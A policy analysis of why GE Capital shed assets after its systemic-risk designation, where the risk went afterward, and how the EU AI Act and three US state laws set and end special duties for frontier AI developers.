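The public record supports a weaker version of this. It does not show whether the regulators' staff suggested any of the sales when they met GE Capital or only commented on sales that GE had already chosen. Either way, the meetings probably made GE more confident that the Council would rescind the designation, which raised p.

In *Regulation by Threat* (2017), Schwarcz and Zaring focused more on companies that the Council had not designated. They argued that the Council can deter these companies from becoming dangerous by making designation plausible and burdensome enough, even if it does not identify every dangerous company correctly. On this view, the lack of published thresholds is useful, because if the Council announced a limit, companies could take as much risk as they liked just below it or rearrange their business so that it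 no longer applied.

GE Capital is an awkward example for the theory that the threat of designation keeps companies from becoming systemically important, because it was already enormous when Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Its case is better evidence of how a company responds after designation, when vague standards are less helpful. A company that can't tell how much it must sell to end its designation has to assume a lower chance of success, so it has less reason to start. In early 2016, AIG's management rejected investors' proposal to break up the company, partly because it doubted that a breakup would end the designation.

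### Evidence that GE would have sold anyway

GE Capital was shrinking before the designation, and the designation did not immediately speed this up. Its total assets were $661 billion at the end of 2008, according to Sherin's letter. They had fallen to $549 billion by the end of 2012, an average of $28 billion a year. Over the next two years, during which GE Capital was designated, they fell by about $24 billion a year. ENI, GE's own measure of GE Capital's size, fell by almost a third between 2008 and 2014.

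The early decline does not completely rule out a regulatory motive. Congress passed Dodd-Frank in 2010, and GE Capital was an obvious candidate for designation, so GE may have sold some assets in anticipation. But it had cut its commercial paper by more than half between the end of 2007 and 2009, before the law passed. The near-collapse of its funding in 2008 had given GE a reason to depend less on finance, whatever Congress did.

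GE gave mostly commercial reasons for the 2015 plan. It thought market conditions favored a sale and wanted to concentrate on its industrial businesses. It expected the finance businesses it kept to earn more than their cost of capital, while big lenders that relied on wholesale funding were struggling to earn enough. Sherin reported more than 450 inquiries from potential buyers within a month of the announcement.

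Companies tend to prefer commercial explanations to saying that a regulator pushed them, so GE's account deserves some skepticism. Commercial and regulatory reasons also overlap. Returns at wholesale-funded lenders were poor partly because markets had become more cautious after 2008 and partly because new rules made such lending less profitable. If GE expected the Federal Reserve's requirements to reduce GE Capital's returns, part of its commercial case for selling came from regulation.

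GE's choice of what to sell is better evidence of its motives. It sold British mortgages, consumer lending in Australia and New Zealand, and banks in countries including Hungary and Latvia. These businesses made GE Capital bigger and more complicated, but they had little to do with the Council's concerns about American money market funds and borrowers. A company interested only in ending its designation could have concentrated on its short-term funding and its largest American businesses. GE kept the lending and leasing connected to jet engines, power equipment and medical scanners, as one would expect of a manufacturer that no longer wanted to be a general lender.

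Levine and Macey report that GE's market value rose by about $50 billion between April 10, 2015, and the Council's decision in June 2016. The shares gained about 20% while the broader market stayed flat. They describe this gain as a benefit of escaping the Federal Reserve's oversight, but the estimates of S are far too small to explain it. AIG's compliance savings, even if they lasted forever, would account for only about $3 billion, and the higher estimate of S is $8 billion.

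The exit condition can be combined with the change in GE's share price. If investors judged the plan correctly, it raised GE's value by pS + G − L. Suppose pS was $8 billion, the highest of these estimates. If the plan accounted for more than $8 billion of the $50 billion gain, or only about a sixth, then G exceeded L and GE had reason to sell even without designation. If pS was $20 billion, the plan would have to account for more than two fifths of the gain to support the same conclusion.

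This calculation favors the commercial explanation, but it assumes that investors were right and that GE had the same expectations when it made the decision. The share price could also have risen for other reasons, such as better prospects for GE's industrial businesses or GE's large share buybacks. Schwarcz and Zaring note, in discussing MetLife's shares, that investors may welcome the end of a designation because the company will save on compliance or because it will be free to take risks that the rules discouraged. A rise in the share price therefore doesn't measure what the designation cost the company in paperwork and staff.

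The commentator Steven Lofchie raised a different objection in *Legislators Boast That Shrinking Size of GE Capital Proves Dodd-Frank Is a Success*. Senator Sherrod Brown and Representative Maxine Waters had said that designated companies now faced a clear choice between stricter oversight and becoming less of a threat. Lofchie replied that Dodd-Frank had made finance more concentrated. The number of American commercial banks had fallen from 6,829 in 2009 to 5,289, and fixed compliance costs weigh most heavily on small firms. This may be a fair criticism of the law as a whole, but the number of banks had been falling for decades, and designation applied to only four companies, none of them small. The bank figures are therefore weak evidence about why GE sold. Lofchie also argued that supporters of the sales ignored harms such as lost jobs, but that concerns whether shrinking GE Capital was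 worthwhile rather than what caused it.

### How other designated companies responded

MetLife and AIG also lost their designations, MetLife by suing and AIG after much smaller changes than GE Capital's. MetLife sued in January 2015. A year later, before the court had ruled, it announced that it would separate much of its American retail insurance business, with about $240 billion of assets. Its chief executive, Steven Kandarian, said the risk of higher capital requirements had contributed to the decision. MetLife completed the separation in August 2017, 16 months after the court struck down its designation, so it either feared losing on appeal or thought the separation made business sense anyway. AIG's total assets fell by only 9% between the end of 2012 and its release in September 2017, compared with 52% at GE Capital. AIG had already shrunk drastically after its 2008 rescue, but Schwarcz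 and Zaring attribute its release partly to the change in the Council's membership after the 2016 election.

The insurer Prudential, the fourth designated company, had not attempted any large program of sales by late 2017, but its designation ended soon afterward. *Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) reports that all four designations had ended by 2019.

Given these cases, p in the exit condition should be only the amount by which selling improves a designated company's chances of release, since the company could also get out by winning in court or waiting for a friendlier Council. In hindsight, GE's sales brought its release forward by perhaps two years. GE could not have known this in 2015, when no company had yet shed its designation and MetLife's lawsuit had only begun.

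### What the designation probably changed

The evidence suggests that GE would have exited most of its lending even if it had not been designated. It had been moving away from lending for years, it sold businesses that mattered little to the Council, and investors appear to have valued the plan for much more than the regulatory savings. The designation more likely affected how much GE sold and how quickly.

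The exit condition also applies to the last part of a plan. Suppose GE would have sold $150 billion of assets for commercial reasons but thought this gave it only a 20% chance of release. Selling another $50 billion would raise the chance to 90%, at a net commercial loss of $2 billion. If S, the value of release, is $8 billion, the 70-point increase is worth $5.6 billion, and GE should sell the extra assets. If S is only $2 billion, the increase is worth $1.4 billion, and GE should keep them. Designation could therefore have caused the final sales even if it cost GE too little to cause the original decision.

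Designation probably also influenced the order of GE's decisions. GE Capital promised to reach its commercial paper target by the end of 2015, and it applied for release when the plan was less than 80% complete. It had a good regulatory reason to hurry, because the stricter rules would begin in 2018 and it would have to start preparing well before then. There was also a good commercial reason, since GE wanted to sell before interest rates rose. GE published nothing that shows which mattered more.

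Settling the matter would require GE's internal forecasts. If its board papers from early 2015 compared the plan's value with and without release from designation, they would show whether the board estimated that G exceeded L. GE has not published such a comparison.

### Whether the threat is still credible

For a company that the Council has not designated, the deterrent is the cost of designation multiplied by the chance of it. If a large lender expects designation to cost it $8 billion and puts the chance at one in four, the expected cost is $2 billion, enough to make it reconsider how it borrows. At one in 200, the expected cost is $40 million, and the lender can probably ignore the threat.

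The chance of designation is now very low. The Council last designated a company in December 2014. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight found the designations committee idle. It declined to judge whether the Council's 2023 guidance was adequate, because the Council was about to change it.

The Council proposed the change on March 25, 2026. According to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), the proposal would withdraw the Biden administration's 2023 guidance, largely restore the first Trump administration's approach, and "lengthen and narrow" the path to designation. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) writes that the Council would also, for the first time, consider obstacles to economic growth when identifying risks to financial stability. American Banker covered the proposal under the headline *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

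GE Capital might have escaped designation under the proposal, because the Council would have had to consider how likely distress was and weigh the benefits of designation against its costs. GE's strong credit rating suggested that distress was unlikely, which would have reduced the expected benefit of stricter rules, even though a failure would have done just as much damage.

The Council would also, as the U.S. Treasury Department describes it, deal first with risks that arise from particular activities, whichever companies carry them out, and then look at individual companies. One advantage is that a rule for money market funds covers every fund, including many too small for the Council to designate. But Kress and colleagues point out that the Council has no power to regulate activities itself. It can only make recommendations, which other agencies may ignore, and by 2019 it had used that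 power once, on money market funds in 2012.

Kress and colleagues also argue that a company's danger to others depends on how its activities fit together. GE Capital, for example, sold commercial paper, leased aircraft and issued store cards, all of which are ordinary businesses. The danger came from one very large company funding long-term loans and leases with notes that investors could refuse to renew within weeks. A regulator in charge of only one of those activities could have missed the danger.

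The off-ramp, which KPMG (2026) lists among the proposal's main features, is close to what Gordon recommended. But Gordon also wrote that the credible possibility of designation disciplines managers. A company that never expects the Council to complete a designation has little reason to follow the Council's list of steps.

According to the U.S. Treasury (2026), staff presented the public comments on the proposal to the Council in July 2026. The Council met again on September 29. The account of that meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), covers household finances, bank supervision and a $9.3 million budget but does not mention the guidance.

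The Council could still revive the threat of designation, because the law still lets it designate companies and a later Council could replace the guidance again, as happened in 2019 and 2023. But GE took more than a year to sell enough of GE Capital to have its designation rescinded, and it began only after the Federal Reserve had presented it with specific requirements. A company has good reason to delay such sales if the threat may disappear at the next election.

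## Where the risk went after 2016

When the Council lifted the designation in June 2016, most of the $272 billion of assets that GE Capital had given up belonged to other owners, and borrowers could still default on the loans among them. Much of the short-term debt that had funded the assets was gone. GE also kept some old obligations that it could not sell without a large loss, and within two years one of them had cost it billions of dollars.

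### The insurance policies GE kept

The old insurance business that GE kept, North American Life & Health, had $36 billion of assets in early 2016. It was a reinsurer, meaning that other insurers had sold policies to the public and passed some or all of the risk to it.

GE (2018) told investors on a call that about 60% of the exposure was in long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes, assisted living and care at home. The business reinsured around 300,000 such policies, 4% of the US total. Most of the rest was structured settlements, which pay injured people over many years after a lawsuit.

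GE took on part of this risk so that it could sell shares in its insurer Genworth in 2004. Bloomberg's *GE's Surprise $15 Billion Shortfall Was 14 Years in Making* (2018) reports that banks warned before the sale that some of Genworth's businesses were too weak for investors. GE agreed to reinsure some of the weakest long-term care policies. Genworth lost $1.2 billion in 2014, after it revised its assumptions and found a calculation error. People who knew GE's contracts asked why GE had left its own assumptions mostly unchanged.

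GE had a chance to sell its reinsurance business during the 2015 divestitures. Bloomberg reported that bankers encouraged a sale, but executives resisted because GE would have had to record a huge charge. GE said it reviewed the business that year and decided to consider a sale when interest rates were more favorable. Both accounts may be true, since low rates make long-dated insurance obligations more expensive to transfer.

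On January 16, 2018, GE (2018) announced a charge of $9.5 billion before tax, or $6.2 billion after tax, because it had set aside too little for future insurance claims. GE Capital would also pay about $15 billion into the insurance business over seven years, starting with $3 billion in early 2018 and followed by about $2 billion a year from 2019 to 2024. The Kansas Insurance Department approved the schedule. The $15 billion is larger than the charge mainly because insurance regulators require reserves for moderately bad conditions, while GE's accounts used its best estimate.

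Reserves for long-term care insurance depend heavily on guesses about the distant future. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $1 billion a year in claims for 40 years, or $40 billion in total before allowing for investment income. If it assumes that better medicine will cut the annual cost by 1% each year, the total falls by about $7 billion, to about $33 billion, even though the claims it is paying now have not changed.

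Claims on GE's insurance policies were higher than expected in 2015, according to a law firm blog's account of the SEC's findings (Cooley PubCo, 2020). Under pressure to avoid losses, GE's insurance managers lowered their projections of future claims, partly by assuming unspecified medical improvements. Claims kept getting worse, and the August 2016 test of the reserves showed a shortfall of $178 million. The managers then adopted a method they called the "rollforward", which projected claims data from the end of 2015 forward nine months and left out the data they had received in 2016. With this method, the shortfall became a surplus of $86 million.

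GE settled with the SEC in December 2020. According to the SEC's *General Electric Agrees to Pay $200 Million Penalty for Disclosure Violations* (2020), GE neither admitted nor denied the findings, which also covered its power business. The SEC objected to what GE had failed to tell investors about its past accounts, but did not allege that the accounts themselves were wrong.

### GE's funding trouble and the end of GE Capital

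GE's power business, which made and serviced turbines for power stations, used GE Capital to make its cash flow look stronger. It sold GE Capital the right to collect customers' payments due in later years and received the cash immediately. Cooley PubCo reports that this practice supplied about a third of GE's industrial cash flow in the first nine months of 2017 and pulled forward about $2.3 billion from 2018 and later. People inside GE called it a "drug" because the business had to keep doing it to get the same effect. GE stopped the practice by the end of 2017.

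In October 2018, S&P cut GE's short-term credit rating to A-2, one level below the top tier, in the same week that GE replaced its chief executive (Bloomberg, *GE Downgrade Hits Company in a Debt Market It Once Ruled*). Moody's then downgraded GE too, partly because of its power business. GE, with $115 billion of debt, could now sell commercial paper only in the market's second tier, which Hartford Business Journal's *GE's debt headaches are growing* describes as smaller and more expensive. GE Capital had by then almost left the commercial paper market. It planned to reduce its commercial paper to zero by the end of 2018, according to The Irish Times.

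GE Capital still had to pay for the insurance shortfall while repaying debt from its years as a much larger company. It had $31 billion of cash at the end of 2017, but over the next three years it would owe $37 billion to its lenders and about $7 billion to the insurance business, which left a gap of $13 billion. GE planned to close the gap by cutting another $15 billion of assets over two years and stopping GE Capital's dividends to its parent. GE (2019) reported that GE Capital reached $15 billion of disposals in 2018 alone and repaid $21 billion of external debt. GE also agreed in principle to pay a $1.5 billion penalty over WMC, its former subprime mortgage lender.

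GE kept its aircraft leasing business longer, until November 2021, when it sold it to AerCap, an Irish lessor, partly for AerCap shares. The deal combined the two largest companies in the industry. The Council had noted GE Capital's leading position in aircraft leasing when it rescinded the designation, and the enlarged AerCap now held that position.

GE then split into GE HealthCare, GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, and GE Aerospace, which makes jet engines and kept the insurance business. In a presentation about the policies, GE said its obligations could run for more than 50 years, so GE Aerospace will probably be paying for policyholders' nursing home care long after GE Capital's last bond matures.

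### What moved to the buyers

A sale changes who loses money if borrowers default, but it does not make default less likely. Suppose a lender sells $10 billion of loans and 5% of the money is never repaid. The new owner loses $500 million, as the old one would have. The danger to everyone else depends on how the new owner raised the $10 billion. If it used 55-day notes, it faces the same risk GE Capital did, that lenders will refuse to renew them. If it used insured deposits, depositors have less reason to withdraw. If it used money that investors committed for ten years, those investors cannot withdraw early, and they bear the loss themselves.

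Synchrony, the largest business GE gave up, funded its credit cards mostly with deposits and remained under Federal Reserve supervision. Wells Fargo, Capital One and Bank of Montreal, which bought nearly $50 billion of commercial loans and leases in their largest deals, were also supervised banks with insured deposits. In those cases, the loans moved to companies with steadier funding and closer oversight than GE Capital had before 2011.

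Wells Fargo's purchase moved loans from one systemically important company to a much bigger one, with about $1.8 trillion of assets. The $32 billion it agreed to buy added less than 2% to that total, so the bank became only slightly more dangerous. Regulators could also restrain the bank. In 2018, after its employees had opened accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing and kept the limit in place for seven years.

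Supervised owners can also sell to unsupervised ones. Wells Fargo had separately bought GE Capital's North American railcar leasing business. In 2025, less than a decade later, it agreed to sell its railcars to GATX, a leasing company, and the investment firm Brookfield. The sale would move the former GE Capital assets out of the banking system.

Other assets went directly to private owners. Canada Pension Plan Investment Board bought Antares Capital, GE Capital's American business that lent to companies owned by private equity firms. Antares is now one of the larger lenders in private credit, in which investment firms make loans that they do not sell on public markets. A pension fund is a safer owner than a company funded by commercial paper, because workers cannot demand their pensions early. But Antares also raises money from outside investors and by securitizing loans, so its funding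 is more complicated than its owner's, and no bank regulator sets its overall capital requirement.

Banks may still be exposed to loans that private funds hold. If a fund buys $10 billion of loans with $4 billion from its investors and $6 billion borrowed from banks, the investors take the first $4 billion of losses. That protects the banks well against ordinary defaults, but they have lent $6 billion against assets they do not control. If they refuse to renew their lending in a panic, the fund may have to sell the loans.

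No one can add up the risk that GE Capital's buyers now carry, because borrowers have probably repaid most of the commercial loans sold in 2015 and 2016, and the buyers have made new ones. The lasting transfer was the business of lending to these customers, which the buyers could make safer or riskier than GE had.

### The debt that disappeared

GE Capital's short-term funding fell by $84 billion between the end of 2012 and early 2016, but only part of that debt went away.

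| Type of funding | Decrease | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial paper | $38 billion | GE Capital repaid it without replacing it |
| Interest Plus and other short-term borrowing | about $8 billion | GE Capital repaid it and closed Interest Plus |
| Deposits | $38 billion | Most of the deposits moved to Synchrony and Goldman Sachs |

Roughly $46 billion, a little more than half, was therefore debt that GE Capital repaid. Savers could still withdraw the deposits, although insurance covered most ordinary accounts. GE's claim that it cut "runnable liabilities" by 86% is correct for GE Capital, but the reduction for the financial system was smaller.

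Short-term borrowing across the financial system may have fallen by less than the full $46 billion. Money market funds that stopped buying GE Capital's paper had to invest their cash somewhere, and some of it probably went to other short-term borrowers. Buyers of GE Capital's assets may also have used short-term debt to fund part of the purchase price. But spreading $46 billion across many borrowers is safer than having one company owe it all, provided that they do not get into trouble together. A single default is then less likely to cause what the Council feared in 2013, losses at dozens of funds at once.

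Having less commercial paper to refinance probably helped GE through its 2018 downgrades. If GE Capital had still owed $43 billion in commercial paper, it would have had to refinance that debt within months in the smaller second tier of the market, where it might not have found enough buyers. GE's borrowing costs rose, but it needed no rescue. Ten years earlier, GE Capital had turned to two federal programs even though GE still had the highest possible credit rating.

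### Whether later events show the rescission was wrong

GE's shares fell by almost 75% in 2017 and 2018, but this is poor evidence against the Council's decision. The Council was concerned about damage to the broader economy, and a company can lose most of its market value without causing such damage. Shareholders cannot demand their money back from a company and can only sell their shares to someone else, so their losses did not drain cash from GE as a run on its notes would have.

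The insurance shortfall would also come due gradually, because policyholders claim when they need care and cannot all demand payment on hearing bad news. GE Capital had to contribute $15 billion, at about $2 billion a year. In 2012, by contrast, lenders and depositors could have quickly withdrawn $98 billion of its funding. If GE and GE Capital had both failed to support the reinsurer, the insurers that sold the original policies would still have owed the benefits. That could have badly hurt a weak insurer such as Genworth, but a national crisis was unlikely because the reinsurer covered only 4% of the country's long-term care policies.

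The shortfall does expose a gap in the Council's review. The Council's public explanation did not discuss whether the insurance reserves were large enough, a question that had become more important as the rest of GE Capital shrank. Insurance accounted for about 14% of total assets in early 2016, and that share was set to rise as GE sold more of the other businesses. GE Capital also had less capital to absorb a mistake. Its assets exceeded its liabilities by $83 billion in 2012 and $38 billion in early 2016. The $6.2 billion after-tax charge would have used up about 7% of the 2012 amount and 16% of the 2016 amount. By GE's figures, the charges it recorded at the end of 2017 raised GE Capital's ratio of debt to equity from 4.6 to 7.1.

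GE's weakness in 2018 is more damaging to the Council's reasoning, because the Council had relied on GE to pay GE Capital's debts. GE and GE Capital weakened within a year of each other, and GE's power business had been relying on GE Capital for cash.

The banks also remained exposed. GE had almost $41 billion of credit lines in November 2018, about as much as when the Council voted, and each of the five biggest Wall Street firms had promised to lend at least $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *GE could be a US$41B problem for big American banks* (2018). GE had drawn only about $2 billion by the end of September. If it had drawn everything and then defaulted, and banks had recovered 40% of their money, a bank with $100 billion of capital that had lent $3.5 billion would have lost $2.1 billion, or about 2% of its capital. A loss of that size would mean a bad quarter for a large bank, though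 it would probably have come when other borrowers were failing too.

These events support the Council's decision more than they undermine it, but they were a mild test. GE kept access to credit throughout, and it got into trouble in 2018 without a wider financial panic. Neither GE nor GE Capital came close to the default that the Council's test assumes, so these events don't show what would have happened if both had run out of money in a year like 2008.

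### Whether supervision would have found the shortfall sooner

A critic of the rescission could argue that the Federal Reserve stopped supervising GE Capital just before supervision was needed. Managers changed the reserve test in August 2016, about two months after the vote. Some people inside the company might have alerted an examiner. One actuary doubted that the assumptions were supportable, and GE's internal auditors questioned the new method. *In GE Probe, Ex-Staffers Say Insurance Risks Were Ignored* (Gryta and Benoit, 2018) draws on an interview with a former employee whom GE Capital had hired to improve oversight of the reserves. This person left in 2016, worried that senior executives in the insurance division were changing numbers and methods without evidence.

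Investors had much less information. According to Gryta and Benoit, GE had dropped its disclosure of long-term care liabilities from part of its annual report for 2012 and did not restore it until February 2018. The SEC found that the GE executives responsible for disclosure did not learn about the increasingly optimistic projections until the second quarter of 2017, though a supervisor with access to internal audit reports could have known earlier.

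The Federal Reserve, however, had that access in 2015, when the managers first lowered their projections. By then it had supervised GE Capital for four years, and Genworth's loss was already a public warning to the whole industry. There is no public sign that the Federal Reserve challenged the reserves. It may have done so privately, since bank examiners keep their findings confidential, but GE did not record a large charge. The Kansas regulator, an outside actuarial firm and GE's auditor were also involved before and after the rescission, and none forced an earlier correction.

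An examiner who rejected the August 2016 method would at first have found a loss of only $178 million, less than 2% of the eventual $9.5 billion charge. Accounting rules required GE to keep its original assumptions as long as the annual test showed a surplus, so a failed test would have reopened them and might have revealed further losses. But the $9.5 billion figure came from a full rebuild of the projections in 2017, which relied partly on new evidence. In one important group of policies, about 40% of all claims from people aged 80 and over had arrived in the previous two years. A review in 2016 would probably have found a serious problem but might have underestimated it.

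Supervision might have done more good by keeping money inside GE Capital. GE planned to take out $35 billion in dividends, and a cautious supervisor could have delayed some of them until it was satisfied with the insurance reserves. The stricter rules due in January 2018 would also have limited dealings between GE Capital and its parent. But GE announced the reserve shortfall that same month, and it had just stopped using GE Capital to collect the power business's cash early.

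An earlier discovery would mainly have benefited GE's investors, including those who bought its bonds in May 2017. Protecting them was the SEC's job, and the Council could not have kept GE Capital designated for that purpose unless it also believed that the company's distress could still damage the wider economy.

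## How developers enter and leave special duties under AI laws

The Council designated GE Capital by name after studying the company, and later released it by another vote. Most AI laws instead apply automatically to any developer that crosses a numerical threshold. A developer can usually tell for itself whether the law covers it, but it can't get out of the special duties by becoming safer. The European Union is a partial exception.

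The EU and three American states set thresholds for training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute has generally produced more capable models. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. The states' threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

### The EU's class of models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has a special class for the most powerful general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. According to *Article 51*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, a model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

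Article 55 of the act lists the extra duties of the provider, the company that puts the model on the market. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

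According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for the systemic-risk class, or after learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics." The Commission must reject the argument if the provider does not prove it. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof, whereas the Council had to make its own case against GE Capital.

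If a provider used 3 × 10^25 operations but the training went badly and the model was much weaker than its leading rivals, the provider would have a plausible argument for the exception. As the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out, the act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A provider with a very capable model and unusually good security would have a harder case, because the exception is for characteristics of the model, and security is part of how a company behaves. Safeguards trained into the model might count, but the article leaves this unclear.

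A provider that stays below 10^25 operations may still face the duties. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, using criteria in an annex to the act. Commission guidance says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The criteria also include how widely businesses and individuals use the model.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

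Article 52 gives this right only to providers whose models the Commission has designated using the annex. It includes no similar procedure for a model that entered the class because of its training compute. The provider of such a model has to make its case at the start, when it may know least about how people will use the model. It also can't reduce the compute it has already used for training. The Commission could help by raising the threshold, which the act lets it do as algorithms and hardware improve. At a threshold of 10^26, a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would no longer fall under the presumption, even if the model hadn't changed.

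The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, but the text as of July 27 shows no changes to Article 52. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class. It is unclear whether, by December 2026, the Commission had designated any model or accepted any provider's argument against classification.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two categories of developer. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started training, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other major changes to the model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates (companies under common control), had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous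 calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

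Large frontier developers also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It has to cover how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased models from theft, and uses its own models internally. The company also regularly sends the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that internal use.

New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same definitions. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The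 bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a yearly independent audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers register with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
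| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law and examines its internal controls. A developer with a perfect audit has the same duties the following year, because the auditor does not decide whether its models are safe enough to need less oversight.

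Each company determines whether it meets the definitions in the law, and no state agency designates developers. In New York and Illinois, a company that qualifies as large files a disclosure statement. Changing the definitions takes a new law. California's bill would have let the attorney general adjust them by regulation, but legislators removed that power to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also dropped a plan for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

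### Whether a developer can leave by falling below a threshold

A developer can escape the heavier state duties if its revenue falls. Suppose a company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has revenue of $600 million in 2026 and $450 million in 2027. It is a large frontier developer in 2027 but not in 2028, so it avoids Illinois's first audits, even though its model can do as much harm in 2028 as in 2027.

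The fall in revenue would also protect the developer from fines. New York's civil penalties for breaking the reporting and transparency rules apply only to large frontier developers, and the Illinois General Assembly limited its penalties in the same way. A smaller frontier developer still has to report incidents, but it would not face these fines for failing to.

A company could also lower the revenue counted under these laws by separating from its parent. The laws include affiliates' revenue, so moving an AI laboratory into a subsidiary doesn't reduce the total. But if a parent distributed its shares in the laboratory to its own shareholders, as GE did with Synchrony, the two companies might no longer be under common control. A laboratory with $300 million of its own revenue could then fall below the $500 million threshold and leave the large category with the same staff and models. The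 leading developers earn far more than $500 million, so this would matter mainly for smaller ones.

New York's original bill would not have let developers leave this way, because it defined large developers by their total spending on computing for training, which can only grow. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state replaced that test with the revenue threshold to match California's law.

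Coverage based on training compute is harder to leave. California and New York cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a developer apparently remains covered after it stops training them. Illinois covers a person who "trains" such a model, so a developer that has stopped could argue that the law no longer applies to it. The difference may matter little in practice, because most duties concern a developer's frontier models. A developer that has withdrawn all of them and trains no more has little to report.

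It is easier to stay below the compute threshold in the first place. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on each of two models has not trained a frontier model under any of the three laws, even if the models work together and are as capable as a single model above the threshold. The EU act, however, would presume that both models posed systemic risk.

A developer cannot end its duties under any of the three state laws by acting more safely. If it delayed a dangerous model, improved its security and invited outside evaluators, it would still have to file the same documents as a careless competitor with similar compute and revenue. Good conduct only helps it avoid violations and incidents. All three laws let developers meet some requirements by following equivalent federal rules, but they then have federal duties in place of those state ones.

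The fixed thresholds give developers the predictability that the Council never gave GE Capital. California's law requires the Department of Technology to consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. These aims are sensible but favor simple measures such as revenue over a judgment about how much harm a model could do.

### Federal control without published rules

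The US government has also controlled some releases since June 2026 without publishing a standard. That month's executive order proposed a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. According to Just Security, the order disclaimed mandatory licensing and invoked no law that would authorize it. But the government then barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, the Brennan Center (2026) reported, and Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models until July 1. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the government for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Under government pressure, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organizations that officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finalized the framework in August but kept it secret,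 according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. A developer therefore has no published way to end the government's control, whereas GE Capital had a list of statutory factors, a yearly review and a written explanation.

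### Regulating the model or the company

The EU bases its special duties on how a particular model is classified. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should instead focus on the large companies that develop the most powerful models. They suggest covering any developer that spent more than a set amount, for example $1 billion, on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

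They argue in part that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering and which performed better with more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Compute is also hard to count. If one model generates training data for another, a regulator has to decide whether to include that work in the second model's total. Regulators also have to decide whether to include failed training runs, and states could answer these questions differently.

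A law could avoid these problems by covering models with dangerous capabilities, regardless of training compute. But developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities, since finding them would bring new duties. The EU's exception partly reverses this incentive, because a provider above 10^25 operations has a reason to test its model if it hopes to show that the model is weak. However, the provider also has a reason to choose tests that are unlikely to reveal dangerous capabilities.

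Ball and Ramakrishnan's best argument is that some dangers come from the company as a whole. A spy could steal a secret training method, or an employee could sabotage security systems. A developer might have one model that is good at working autonomously but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Testing each model separately might reveal little to worry about, even though the two could be dangerous together. Kress and colleagues made a similar argument about financial companies.

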